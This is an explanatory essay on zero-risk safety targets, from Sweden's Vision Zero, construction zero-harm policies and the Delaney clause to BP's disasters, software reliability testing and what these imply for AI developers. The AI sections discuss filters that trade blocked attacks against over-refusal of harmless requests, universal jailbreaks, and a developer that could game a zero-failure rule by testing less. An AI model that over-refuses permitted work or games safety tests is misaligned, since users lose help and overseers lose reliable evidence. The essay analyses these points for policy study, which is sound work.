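Sweden has also set interim limits on road deaths. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, reports that the country met its target of halving road deaths by 2020 and then set a maximum of 133 for 2030. Meeting that limit would require a cut of about a third in five years, from 203 deaths. SAFER (2026), a Swedish traffic safety research centre, reports that progress is too slow. Sweden treats the limit as a stage towards zero, although by Nelson's reasoning it permits 133 deaths.

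It is hard to tell how much of the fall Vision Zero caused, since cars and emergency medicine were improving everywhere. The European Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) found that Swedish road deaths fell by 26% between 2012 and 2021, while deaths in the European Union as a whole fell by 25%. The similar declines are a reason for caution about crediting Vision Zero, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Several other EU countries had adopted similar policies by then, and Sweden, which already had some of the safest roads in Europe, had probably made its easiest improvements.

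The evidence is better for the 2+1 road, one of the measures that Vision Zero produced. It has three lanes, two in one direction and one in the other, with a barrier between the opposing directions. The middle lane changes direction every few kilometres so that everyone can overtake. Sweden opened the first one in 1998 on a route with many fatal crashes, despite much scepticism. The design cuts deaths by around 80%, because a driver who drifts out of lane hits a barrier instead of an oncoming car. Some of the improvement on the first route may have been luck, as a road chosen for its bad record tends to do better afterwards anyway. But the design is now common across Sweden, and it is clear how the barrier prevents deaths.

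Supporters of zero also cite the construction of the London 2012 Olympic venues, where the organisers adopted "zero tolerance" of unsafe conditions. About 12,000 people worked 80 million hours on the project without a death, apparently a first for a modern Olympics. The absence of deaths is weaker evidence than it appears. Eighty million hours is about 40,000 years of full-time work, and roughly two in every 100,000 British construction workers died on the job each year, so an ordinary British project of that size would average 0.8 deaths and have none about 45% of the time. The project's accident rate is better evidence because it is based on many more events, and it was unusually low for construction.

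### Objections to zero, and the replies

Many critics say that zero is unattainable and that people stop trying when they realise it. In medicine, nobody yet knows how to prevent some harms, such as a bad reaction to a drug the patient has never taken before. Hospitals can greatly reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins but not eliminate them, because even the best procedure sometimes fails and staff can't always follow it perfectly. New equipment also causes injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Critics of zero-harm targets in hospitals think it demoralises exhausted clinicians to ask them for a result they cannot deliver.

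Burnham (2015), the safety director of an American utility contractor, describes an employee waiting at a red light when a texting driver hits the vehicle from behind. The driver could have prevented the injury, but the employee and the company could not. Burnham also worries that people may relax after the first injury of the year, because the target has already been missed. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) suggests that such programmes may inspire some workers and put off others, who consider the goal unattainable in dangerous work.

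Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues reply that a goal has to be approachable but need not be fully attainable. Political movements have pursued freedom and equality as goals of this kind for centuries. Police forces do not aim for an optimal number of manslaughters, and nobody proposes an acceptable number of slaves. Experiments on motivation also show that harder goals generally produce more effort, up to the point where people give up.

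This is a good defence of zero as a long-term aim, because a road authority that falls short can still build another barrier. The objection holds for a nurse whose ward has a monthly target of zero, because the nurse has far fewer options. Burnham's solution is to demand perfection only in things that people control, such as wearing protective equipment every time, since no worker can promise never to be hurt.

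Economists object to the cost. Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that a country determined to eliminate road deaths could spend so much on it that more people would die of other causes, partly because expensive regulation makes a country poorer and poorer people die younger. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that the link between national income and lifespan is too uncertain to convert a cost into a number of deaths. They add that the policy does not give safety absolute priority, which would have required Sweden to stop all traffic in 1997. Vision Zero allows compromises with cost and mobility but treats them as temporary, whereas a cost-benefit analyst regards the right compromise as final.

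The reply deals with the point about national income but not with the simpler one about budgets. A road authority that spends its money on a barrier where one person dies every fifty years can't spend it at a junction where someone dies every year. An authority aiming for zero still needs a way to decide what to do first, and comparing costs with lives saved is the obvious one.

Another problem with a counted target is that people can meet it by not reporting injuries. Even without a target, reporting is poor. HSE cites a study of patients at a Liverpool emergency department, which found that employers had reported only 30% of the workplace injuries they were legally required to report. Rewarding low numbers makes underreporting worse. When the US Veterans Health Administration required its hospitals to see new patients within 14 days, some lacked the staff, and employees altered records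 to make it appear that they had met the requirement. Critics in medicine argue that clinicians, on whom hospitals depend for reports of harm, could respond to a zero target in the same way. If they did, nobody could tell whether the hospital had reached zero.

Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) describe zero injuries at work as a process rather than a target in *Vision Zero*, which avoids much of the objection that zero targets encourage false reporting. If nobody's pay depends on the injury count, there is less reason to falsify it. Swedish road deaths are also much harder to hide than a sprained wrist on a building site. However, many companies with zero-injury policies reward people for low counts, and the objection applies to them whatever they call the policy.

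Other critics suspect that zero policies make work more dangerous. In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) compared large British building contractors with and without zero policies over four years. They found a slightly higher risk of death or life-changing injury under the zero policies, and called this a possible "zero paradox". They suggest that talk of zero may discourage people from discussing what goes wrong.

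The details come from *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020), a critique by Neucom, an accident investigation firm that supports the goal of zero harm.

| | Nine firms with a zero policy | Eleven firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty sorted the firms by reading their websites, and Neucom objects that a website doesn't show what happens on a work site. One safety director called his company's zero policy window dressing for clients. Turnover is also a rough measure of how much dangerous work a firm does. Even with perfect data, with this many accidents, chance alone would produce a gap between rates of seven and six about one time in six. Sherratt and Dainty also advise caution.

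Neucom also argues that three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke, a contractor with a "Mission Zero" policy, and that the firm belongs in the non-zero group because its sites were badly managed. This is unconvincing because zero policies could never fail if a firm stopped counting as a zero firm once people died there. The study doesn't show that the policies cause injuries, but it also gives no sign that they prevented serious ones.

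Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues doubt that zero targets suppress discussion, since Vision Zero has provoked intense debate among road safety organisations. That is a fair answer about Swedish roads, but we can learn little from it about building sites.

Laing O'Rourke changed its policy in 2015 to concentrate on preventing deaths. Construction Management, a trade magazine, reported that the union UCATT opposed the change. A regional secretary said that minor injuries matter to workers because they can mean lost pay. Vision Zero also gives too little attention to lesser injuries, and its defenders acknowledge this by calling for more.

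### Low injury counts before major disasters

Managers often assume that preventing small injuries also prevents large accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If all three have the same causes, a company that eliminates minor injuries will eliminate the major ones too.

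British injury records don't fit well with Heinrich's idea of a fixed ratio between minor and serious injuries. Cooper, in *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries & fatalities*, found that injuries needing a few days off work fell by about 66% over roughly three decades to 2018, while deaths and serious injuries together stayed at about 24,000 a year. Part of the contrast comes from a 2012 change that raised the threshold for reporting a lesser injury from more than three days off work to more than seven, which removed 29,000 cases within a year. Deaths, which are a tiny part of the 24,000, also fell by more than half. But serious injuries clearly did not fall in step with minor ones.

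BP relied on injury counts at its Texas City refinery, which had a very low rate of personal injuries in 2004. On 23 March 2005, during a restart, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented directly to the air, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured, many of them in or near temporary office trailers that managers had placed close by.

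The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation concluded that the injury rate had misled BP about the danger of a major accident. Other available evidence included at least eight earlier releases of vapour from the same drum or its stack since 1994, two of which had caught fire. These releases need not have added to the injury count, because vapour that drifts away without igniting causes no injuries. The refinery had also had 23 deaths in the previous 30 years.

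Five years later, on 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Hours before the blowout, the crew had run a pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The readings showed that it was not, but the crew and BP's supervisors explained them away.

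Transocean told shareholders that it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010 and paid its executives safety bonuses, even though eleven people had died in one accident that year. The claim was correct by the company's own formula, which gave great weight to the injury rate across the whole fleet. The eleven deaths hardly changed that rate.

The injury counts failed to predict these disasters because they measured injuries such as falls and cuts. Handrails and gloves prevent those injuries, but they don't help anyone interpret a pressure test correctly. Low counts may also create false confidence. An unnamed contractor with a Mission Zero campaign told SHP, a British safety magazine, that minor accidents had "effectively zero" value as a warning of severe ones.

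Defenders of Vision Zero concede that a nuclear plant can have dry floors and careful welders and still be close to a meltdown. They think the problem matters less on the roads, where planners can see the danger from hundreds of separate fatal crashes a year, though even there the risk of a tunnel fire or a bridge collapse would not show up in the statistics beforehand.

### Zero as a condition of approval

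Laws that make zero risk a condition of approval are rare. The best-known is the Delaney clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. The FDA cannot consider the additive's benefits or how small the risk is. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

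In 1958, chemists could typically detect a substance in food only down to around one part per million, so in practice a rule allowing no carcinogen excluded only amounts above that level. By the 1980s they could often detect one part per billion or less, so the same food that had once passed as free of a carcinogen could now fail.

The problem was worst with drugs for farm animals. In 1962 Congress had allowed farmers to use cancer-causing drugs on livestock as long as inspectors using an approved method found no residue in the meat. As the methods improved, inspectors found residues. The FDA eventually replaced zero with a tolerable risk by redefining "no residue" as an amount that would add no more than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer.

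In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in animals. It estimated a user's lifetime risk at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing colourings had no exception for trivial risks, and it overturned the approvals.

For pesticides, the clause produced odd results. It applied when processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed in the raw crop, but regulators could weigh risks against benefits for the crop itself. The same chemical could be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. The rule could also block a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while a more dangerous old one stayed in use. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt negligible risks, but another court ruled against it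 in 1992. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. For cancer, regulators generally interpret this as a lifetime risk of no more than about one in a million.

The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and some medicines, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The law required the ban even though the agency said that the hormonal mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not support claims of a danger to people.

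If this was a mistake, it may have done little harm, since manufacturers have other red dyes. A zero condition has advantages when substitutes are plentiful. It is simple, and companies can't wear a regulator down by arguing over the size of a risk. It does far more harm when the forbidden product would have replaced something worse.

### What zero would ask of an AI developer

A developer that adopted zero as a long-term aim would first have to say which harms the aim covers, as Sweden did when it left out minor injuries. It would then treat each serious harm as a fault in its own design. If someone took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice, the developer could not close the case by pointing to a notice that tells users to consult a doctor, because people predictably ignore such notices. It would have to change the model or the product around it, and set limits with deadlines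 so that outsiders could check its progress. Outsiders would also need a way to enforce those limits. Sweden gave road designers the main responsibility for safety but never passed a general law to enforce that responsibility, and relied largely on an ethical code.

Under a target based on incident counts, an AI company would aim for a quarter or year with no reported serious incidents. Staff whose bonuses depended on the target could classify incidents as misuse or look less hard for them. The company could also reach zero by making a model refuse so many medical questions that it was of little use. And a low count of everyday harms would be as poor a guide to the risk of catastrophic failure as BP's injury rate was to the danger of the tower at Texas City. O'Neill's rules would transfer to AI better than his zero-injury target. A developer could require staff to report every serious incident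 to the chief executive within a day, with a proposed fix, and punish them for concealing incidents rather than for the incidents.

If zero failures were a condition of approval, a model that had ever shown a specified failure would be kept off the market. A rule that a pedestrian detector must never miss anyone in any test would amount to a ban, since the error rate of a learned system rarely falls to zero. A regulator could write a narrower rule, such as one forbidding the release of a model while testers know of any way to get working instructions for a nerve agent out of it. But such a rule would depend on how hard the testers looked, just as the Delaney clause became stricter when chemists' instruments became more sensitive. Most food companies could do nothing about those improvements, but an AI developer that tests its own models could pass more easily by testing less, so a zero-failure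 condition would need testers whom the developer does not control.

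## Why no usable technology reaches zero risk

Critics who call zero risk unattainable usually mean that nobody yet knows how to prevent certain harms, a problem that more research might solve. A stronger claim is that no technology can reach zero risk and still be of any use. Several arguments support this claim, but some prove less than they seem to.

### Small risks and very many uses

Suppose each use of a product has a probability p of causing harm, independently of every other use. The chance that N uses cause no harm is then (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, the product will almost certainly never harm a person who uses it a few times a day. But an AI service with the same risk per conversation that handles a billion conversations a day will cause one harm a day on average. It has a 37% chance of getting through a day without harm, and a chance of less than one in 10^158 of getting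 through a year. For a 90% chance of a year without harm, p would have to be about one in 3.5 trillion.

A smaller system can have years without a fatal accident and still be no safer per use. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, put the expected number of fatal train accidents on Norway's railways at 0.17 a year by 2011, excluding accidents at level crossings, which gives an 84% chance of a year without one. A network with a hundred times the traffic and the same accident rate would average 17 a year, and would have a year without one about once in 27 million years. Norway's railways still carried risk in the years without deaths. No train passengers died in 19 of the 50 years to 2011, but a collision in 1975 killed 27 people and another in 2000 killed 19.

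The formula assumes that harms are independent, which is often false for software because every copy has the same faults. Imagine a service with a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of harming 1,000 people at once. It still harms one person a day on average, but it has a 69% chance of a year without harm. A regulator who judged services by their harm-free years would prefer it to a service that harms people independently at the same average rate.

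### When the useful property is the dangerous one

Speed makes cars useful, but it also kills people. Limiting cars to walking pace would prevent nearly all road deaths, but few people would bother to drive. Useful research in biology can also require working with dangerous things. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. An AI model that can help with such work can also help someone who wants to do harm.

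Developers try to separate the two kinds of user with a filter, a smaller AI system that scores each request and blocks those above a chosen threshold. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

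The filter misses one harmful request and refuses about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. The developer can lower the threshold to catch the last harmful request, but the filter will then block more harmless ones. For the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers first set limits on how many extra harmless requests the system could block, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

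The same trade-off appears when a developer changes a model's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of several models with and without the standing instructions, including safety instructions, that they receive on the company's website. The harmless requests in the tests were about sensitive subjects, so the models would probably refuse harmless requests less often in ordinary use.

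| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with instructions | Harmless requests refused, without → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

With the instructions, all four models handled harmful requests more safely but also refused harmless ones more often. Anthropic graded strictly, so some of the failures were mild. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely, as a drug charity might.

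A better model can still improve on both measures. With the instructions, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both harmful and harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. These are mostly small, older models. Two other AI models graded the answers and often disagreed about which were harmful.

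Filters have also improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one, and that testers found harder to get past. A high refusal rate is therefore often a sign of a poor filter, and a developer can't excuse it as an unavoidable result of safety. But someone still has to choose the threshold for even a good filter.

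When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model's filters stricter than it thought ideal. The filters sent requests on certain subjects, including almost all of biology, to a less capable model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, but the filters still diverted professional work in virology and toxicology. Even with strict filters, Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out every "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards.

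### Hazards that nobody has listed

The National Academies describe the core of safety engineering as identifying every harm a system could cause. Engineers can make a very long list of harms, but they cannot prove that it is complete.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the risk of some systems will never be zero. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. They concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water,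 so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

Each of these faults was minor by itself. Perrow blamed the way they combined, and he thought two properties make such combinations inevitable. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. The two properties also need opposite kinds of management, because operators must be free to improvise when something unexpected happens but must follow strict central rules when there is no time to think. Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one can interact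 with the other parts.

Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the nature of the system, however rarely it happens. Passenger jets are complex and tightly coupled, yet their fatal accidents are extremely rare. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that well-run organisations can operate such systems for years with few serious accidents. Perrow also gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to refute.

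Even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, was less of a surprise than his theory suggests. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues about this mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The theory is a good reason not to expect zero accidents from a complex, tightly coupled system, but a weaker reason to give up such a system, as Perrow wanted to do with nuclear power.

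By Perrow's criteria, an AI agent is more tightly coupled to the world than a chatbot that only gives advice. An agent that reads email, runs code and passes its results to other agents also has more possible interactions. Designers can loosen the coupling to some extent, for example by making the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible.

### Safeguards that create other risks

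Norwegian railway rules require staff to apply the parking brake when a train stands for more than four hours. In 2010 a set of empty container wagons rolled from a shunting yard down to Oslo's harbour after an operator released the track brake by mistake. Nobody had applied the parking brake, because the staff at the yard didn't know the rule. But parking brakes can also cause accidents. In 1993 a driver set off in a heavy locomotive with the parking brake still on and noticed smoke after about ten kilometres. He stopped, climbed down and released the brake. The locomotive rolled away backwards and hit a local train, killing several people.

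A safeguard can also push people towards something more dangerous. The website Cost of Living gives the example of a railway that becomes completely safe but so expensive that its passengers switch to cars. Elvik and Voll put the risk of death for a car driver in Norway at 5 to 35 times that of a train passenger, depending on which years they counted. At the lower figure, making the railway perfectly safe would increase total deaths if more than a fifth of its passengers switched to cars. At the higher figure, the threshold would be about 3%.

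In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a new technology until its supporters have shown that it will do no harm. He argued that people who follow this rule never get the experience that would teach them to make the technology safer, and that they keep the old dangers it would have removed. Where people can't predict the dangers, he preferred to invest in resilience, the ability to notice harm and recover from it.

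Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would delay the model's benefits to every user by weeks or months. It therefore released the model with a crude filter, whose drawbacks fell mostly on biologists.

The new risks Wildavsky describes can be smaller than the ones they replace. The barriers on Sweden's 2+1 roads, for instance, removed far more danger than they added. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. They usually can when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they might not if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

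René Amalberti, a French researcher on human error, argued in 2001 that efforts to improve a very safe system can backfire. Adding rules, automating work and reducing human error make a dangerous system fairly safe. But he thought these methods stop working as a system approaches about one disaster per ten million events. Operators who never encounter errors lose practice at recovering from them. Rules accumulate, and people ignore those that seem pointless. The few remaining accidents come from combinations of events that looked harmless, so they are hard to predict from earlier incidents. Amalberti advised tolerating small errors that people can catch and correct.

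Elvik and Voll looked for these effects on Norway's railways and found some. Trains passed stop signals almost 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011. In many cases the signal was faulty and the track was clear, but in others another train was on the track ahead. None of the thousands of cases since 2000 led to a collision, partly because an automatic system brakes the train. Some drivers had come to rely on that system to stop for them. The railway had also dropped the conductor's second check of the signal on freight trains.

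These adaptations probably reduced the safeguards' benefit, but there is no sign that they outweighed it. The railways' accident rate fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. Amalberti's argument is also about systems that are already extremely safe, whereas Fable 5.1, even with its instructions in place, mishandled about one in 200 of the harmful requests in Anthropic's test. AI developers therefore have little reason to worry about too much safety for now. The drivers' habits are more relevant to them, because a person who approves an agent's actions all day and never sees a bad one may stop checking.

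### What the mathematical limits prove

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out safe AI, often citing the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Adding a harmful action to the end of any harmless program creates one that does harm exactly when the original stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem. In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

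The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, is never wrong and always gives a verdict. It doesn't show that any particular program is unsafe or impossible to prove safe. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. Engineers can also accept only programs written so that their safety can be proved.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation to produce one word and then stops, so in principle somebody could check its output for every possible input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 fragments each, which is too many to check. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes from impossibility results of this kind that people could not control a superintelligent AI, but this conclusion needs further premises about such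 a system.

Other theorems are about "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce them at a minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised the result by comparing the tasks of producing and recognising true statements.

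For the recognition task, they imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take the test because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

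error rate when producing statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements that it classifies as true and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. If a well-calibrated model gets 10% of the test wrong and far more of its possible outputs are false than true, at least about 20% of what it produces is false.

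The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model gives a falsehood a high probability, it will sometimes produce that falsehood. If it gives many true statements a low probability, a calibrated model still has to produce low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training distribution. Most of these will be false, because falsehoods far outnumber truths.

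Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up in future will be ones the model has never seen and can only guess at. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, which come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to about 8%.

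These results assume a base model, which has learned to imitate text but has had no further training. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for such models. Later training can make a model say "I don't know", but developers often discourage this because most tests give no marks for it, so a model scores higher by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting marks for wrong answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is 80% sure of its answer would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

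Abstaining can also prevent right answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, abstained from answering factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

The limits depend on the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough, unless a further assumption holds. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a model of learning in which an algorithm sees more and more examples of an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. In this model, for any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. None of these theorems is about harm. An error such as a wrong birthday usually hurts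 nobody, and harm can also come from true statements, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

### Removing one hazard completely

The best reply to all these arguments is that engineers can sometimes remove a particular hazard altogether, which they call inherently safe design. If p is exactly zero, then (1 − p)^N is 1 however large N is, so the hazard causes no accidents even at a billion uses a day. When a railway replaces a level crossing with a bridge, trains can no longer hit cars there, and this doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on a low failure rate.

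The same is possible with software. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using only a database and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. The theorems don't rule this out because the system isn't designed to imitate the range of human language, which also makes it far less useful than a language model.

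Removing one hazard doesn't make the total risk zero. A bridge that carries a road over a railway prevents collisions at a crossing, but a vehicle can still reach the track another way. In 2001 a driver in northern England ran off a motorway beside such a bridge and ended up on the line below. A passenger train hit the vehicle and then collided with a freight train, and ten people died.

An AI developer can make it impossible for an agent to transfer money from a company's bank account by giving it no access to the account. The agent might still persuade an employee to make the transfer, which is a different hazard. Harmful advice is much harder to rule out this way, because a model writes it with the same ability it uses to write good advice.

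## Showing that failures are rare enough

Engineers can seldom remove a hazard completely, so developers usually have to show that harm will be rare. The obvious way is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. This works for moderate failure-rate targets, but for the strictest ones the test would take impractically long.

### What a clean record proves

If a system has a probability p of failing on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

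(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company that gives a drug to 1,500 patients and sees no liver failure can say with 95% confidence that the drug causes liver failure in no more than one patient in 500. This figure is an upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that treating it as an estimate of the frequency can make a side effect look more common than it is.

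A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

This method works for many engineering targets. The shutdown system that was allowed to fail at most once in 5,000 demands would need about 15,000 successful trials. But regulators want each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

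Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar answer by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t hours without failing, their formula puts the chance that it survives another s hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give the program only even odds of surviving another 1,000, and would have to watch for a billion hours to give it even odds of surviving a billion more.

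An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident. But in one of their examples, an observer tests the program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million more without failing. To get those odds, the observer must more or less believe in them before the test starts, so the test adds almost nothing.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours was absurd. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of experiencing the failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

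### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several of engineers' ideas for avoiding the long test. The first was to fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

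Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version is a sign that the others may fail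 too.

Engineers can't solve this problem by measuring how often versions fail together, because that rate must also be extremely low. Butler and Finelli give an example in which shared failures occur once in ten million hours. A tester could watch for a hundred years, see none, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

A good development process is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company has used a method n times and always succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

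Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators must either accept a lower standard of reliability or give up measuring it by experiment, and disliked both options. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could then validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Both conclusions are about demonstrating the reliability, not achieving it. US telephone switches had met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only because many copies had been in use for years.

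The argument has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the aviation target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks they should measure it where they can, because a firm that only follows a standard may miss a worthwhile chance to reduce risk, which is a problem under the ALARP rule.

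### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators ask software developers to follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard for writing and checking code, instead of asking for a measured failure rate. The standard grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could cause a fatal crash, to level E, where it would have no effect. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

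The method depends on written requirements. Suppose one of them is that the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, may open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The developer links this requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true, a different one each time. The developer must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement or that no test reaches.

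This makes it much harder for coding mistakes to go unnoticed. The very low accident rate of airliners suggests that the approach works, but it doesn't show how often any particular program fails. The approach also can't correct a bad requirement. Boeing designed software on the 737 MAX to push the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. The software did so when the sensor gave a false reading, and 346 people died in two crashes.

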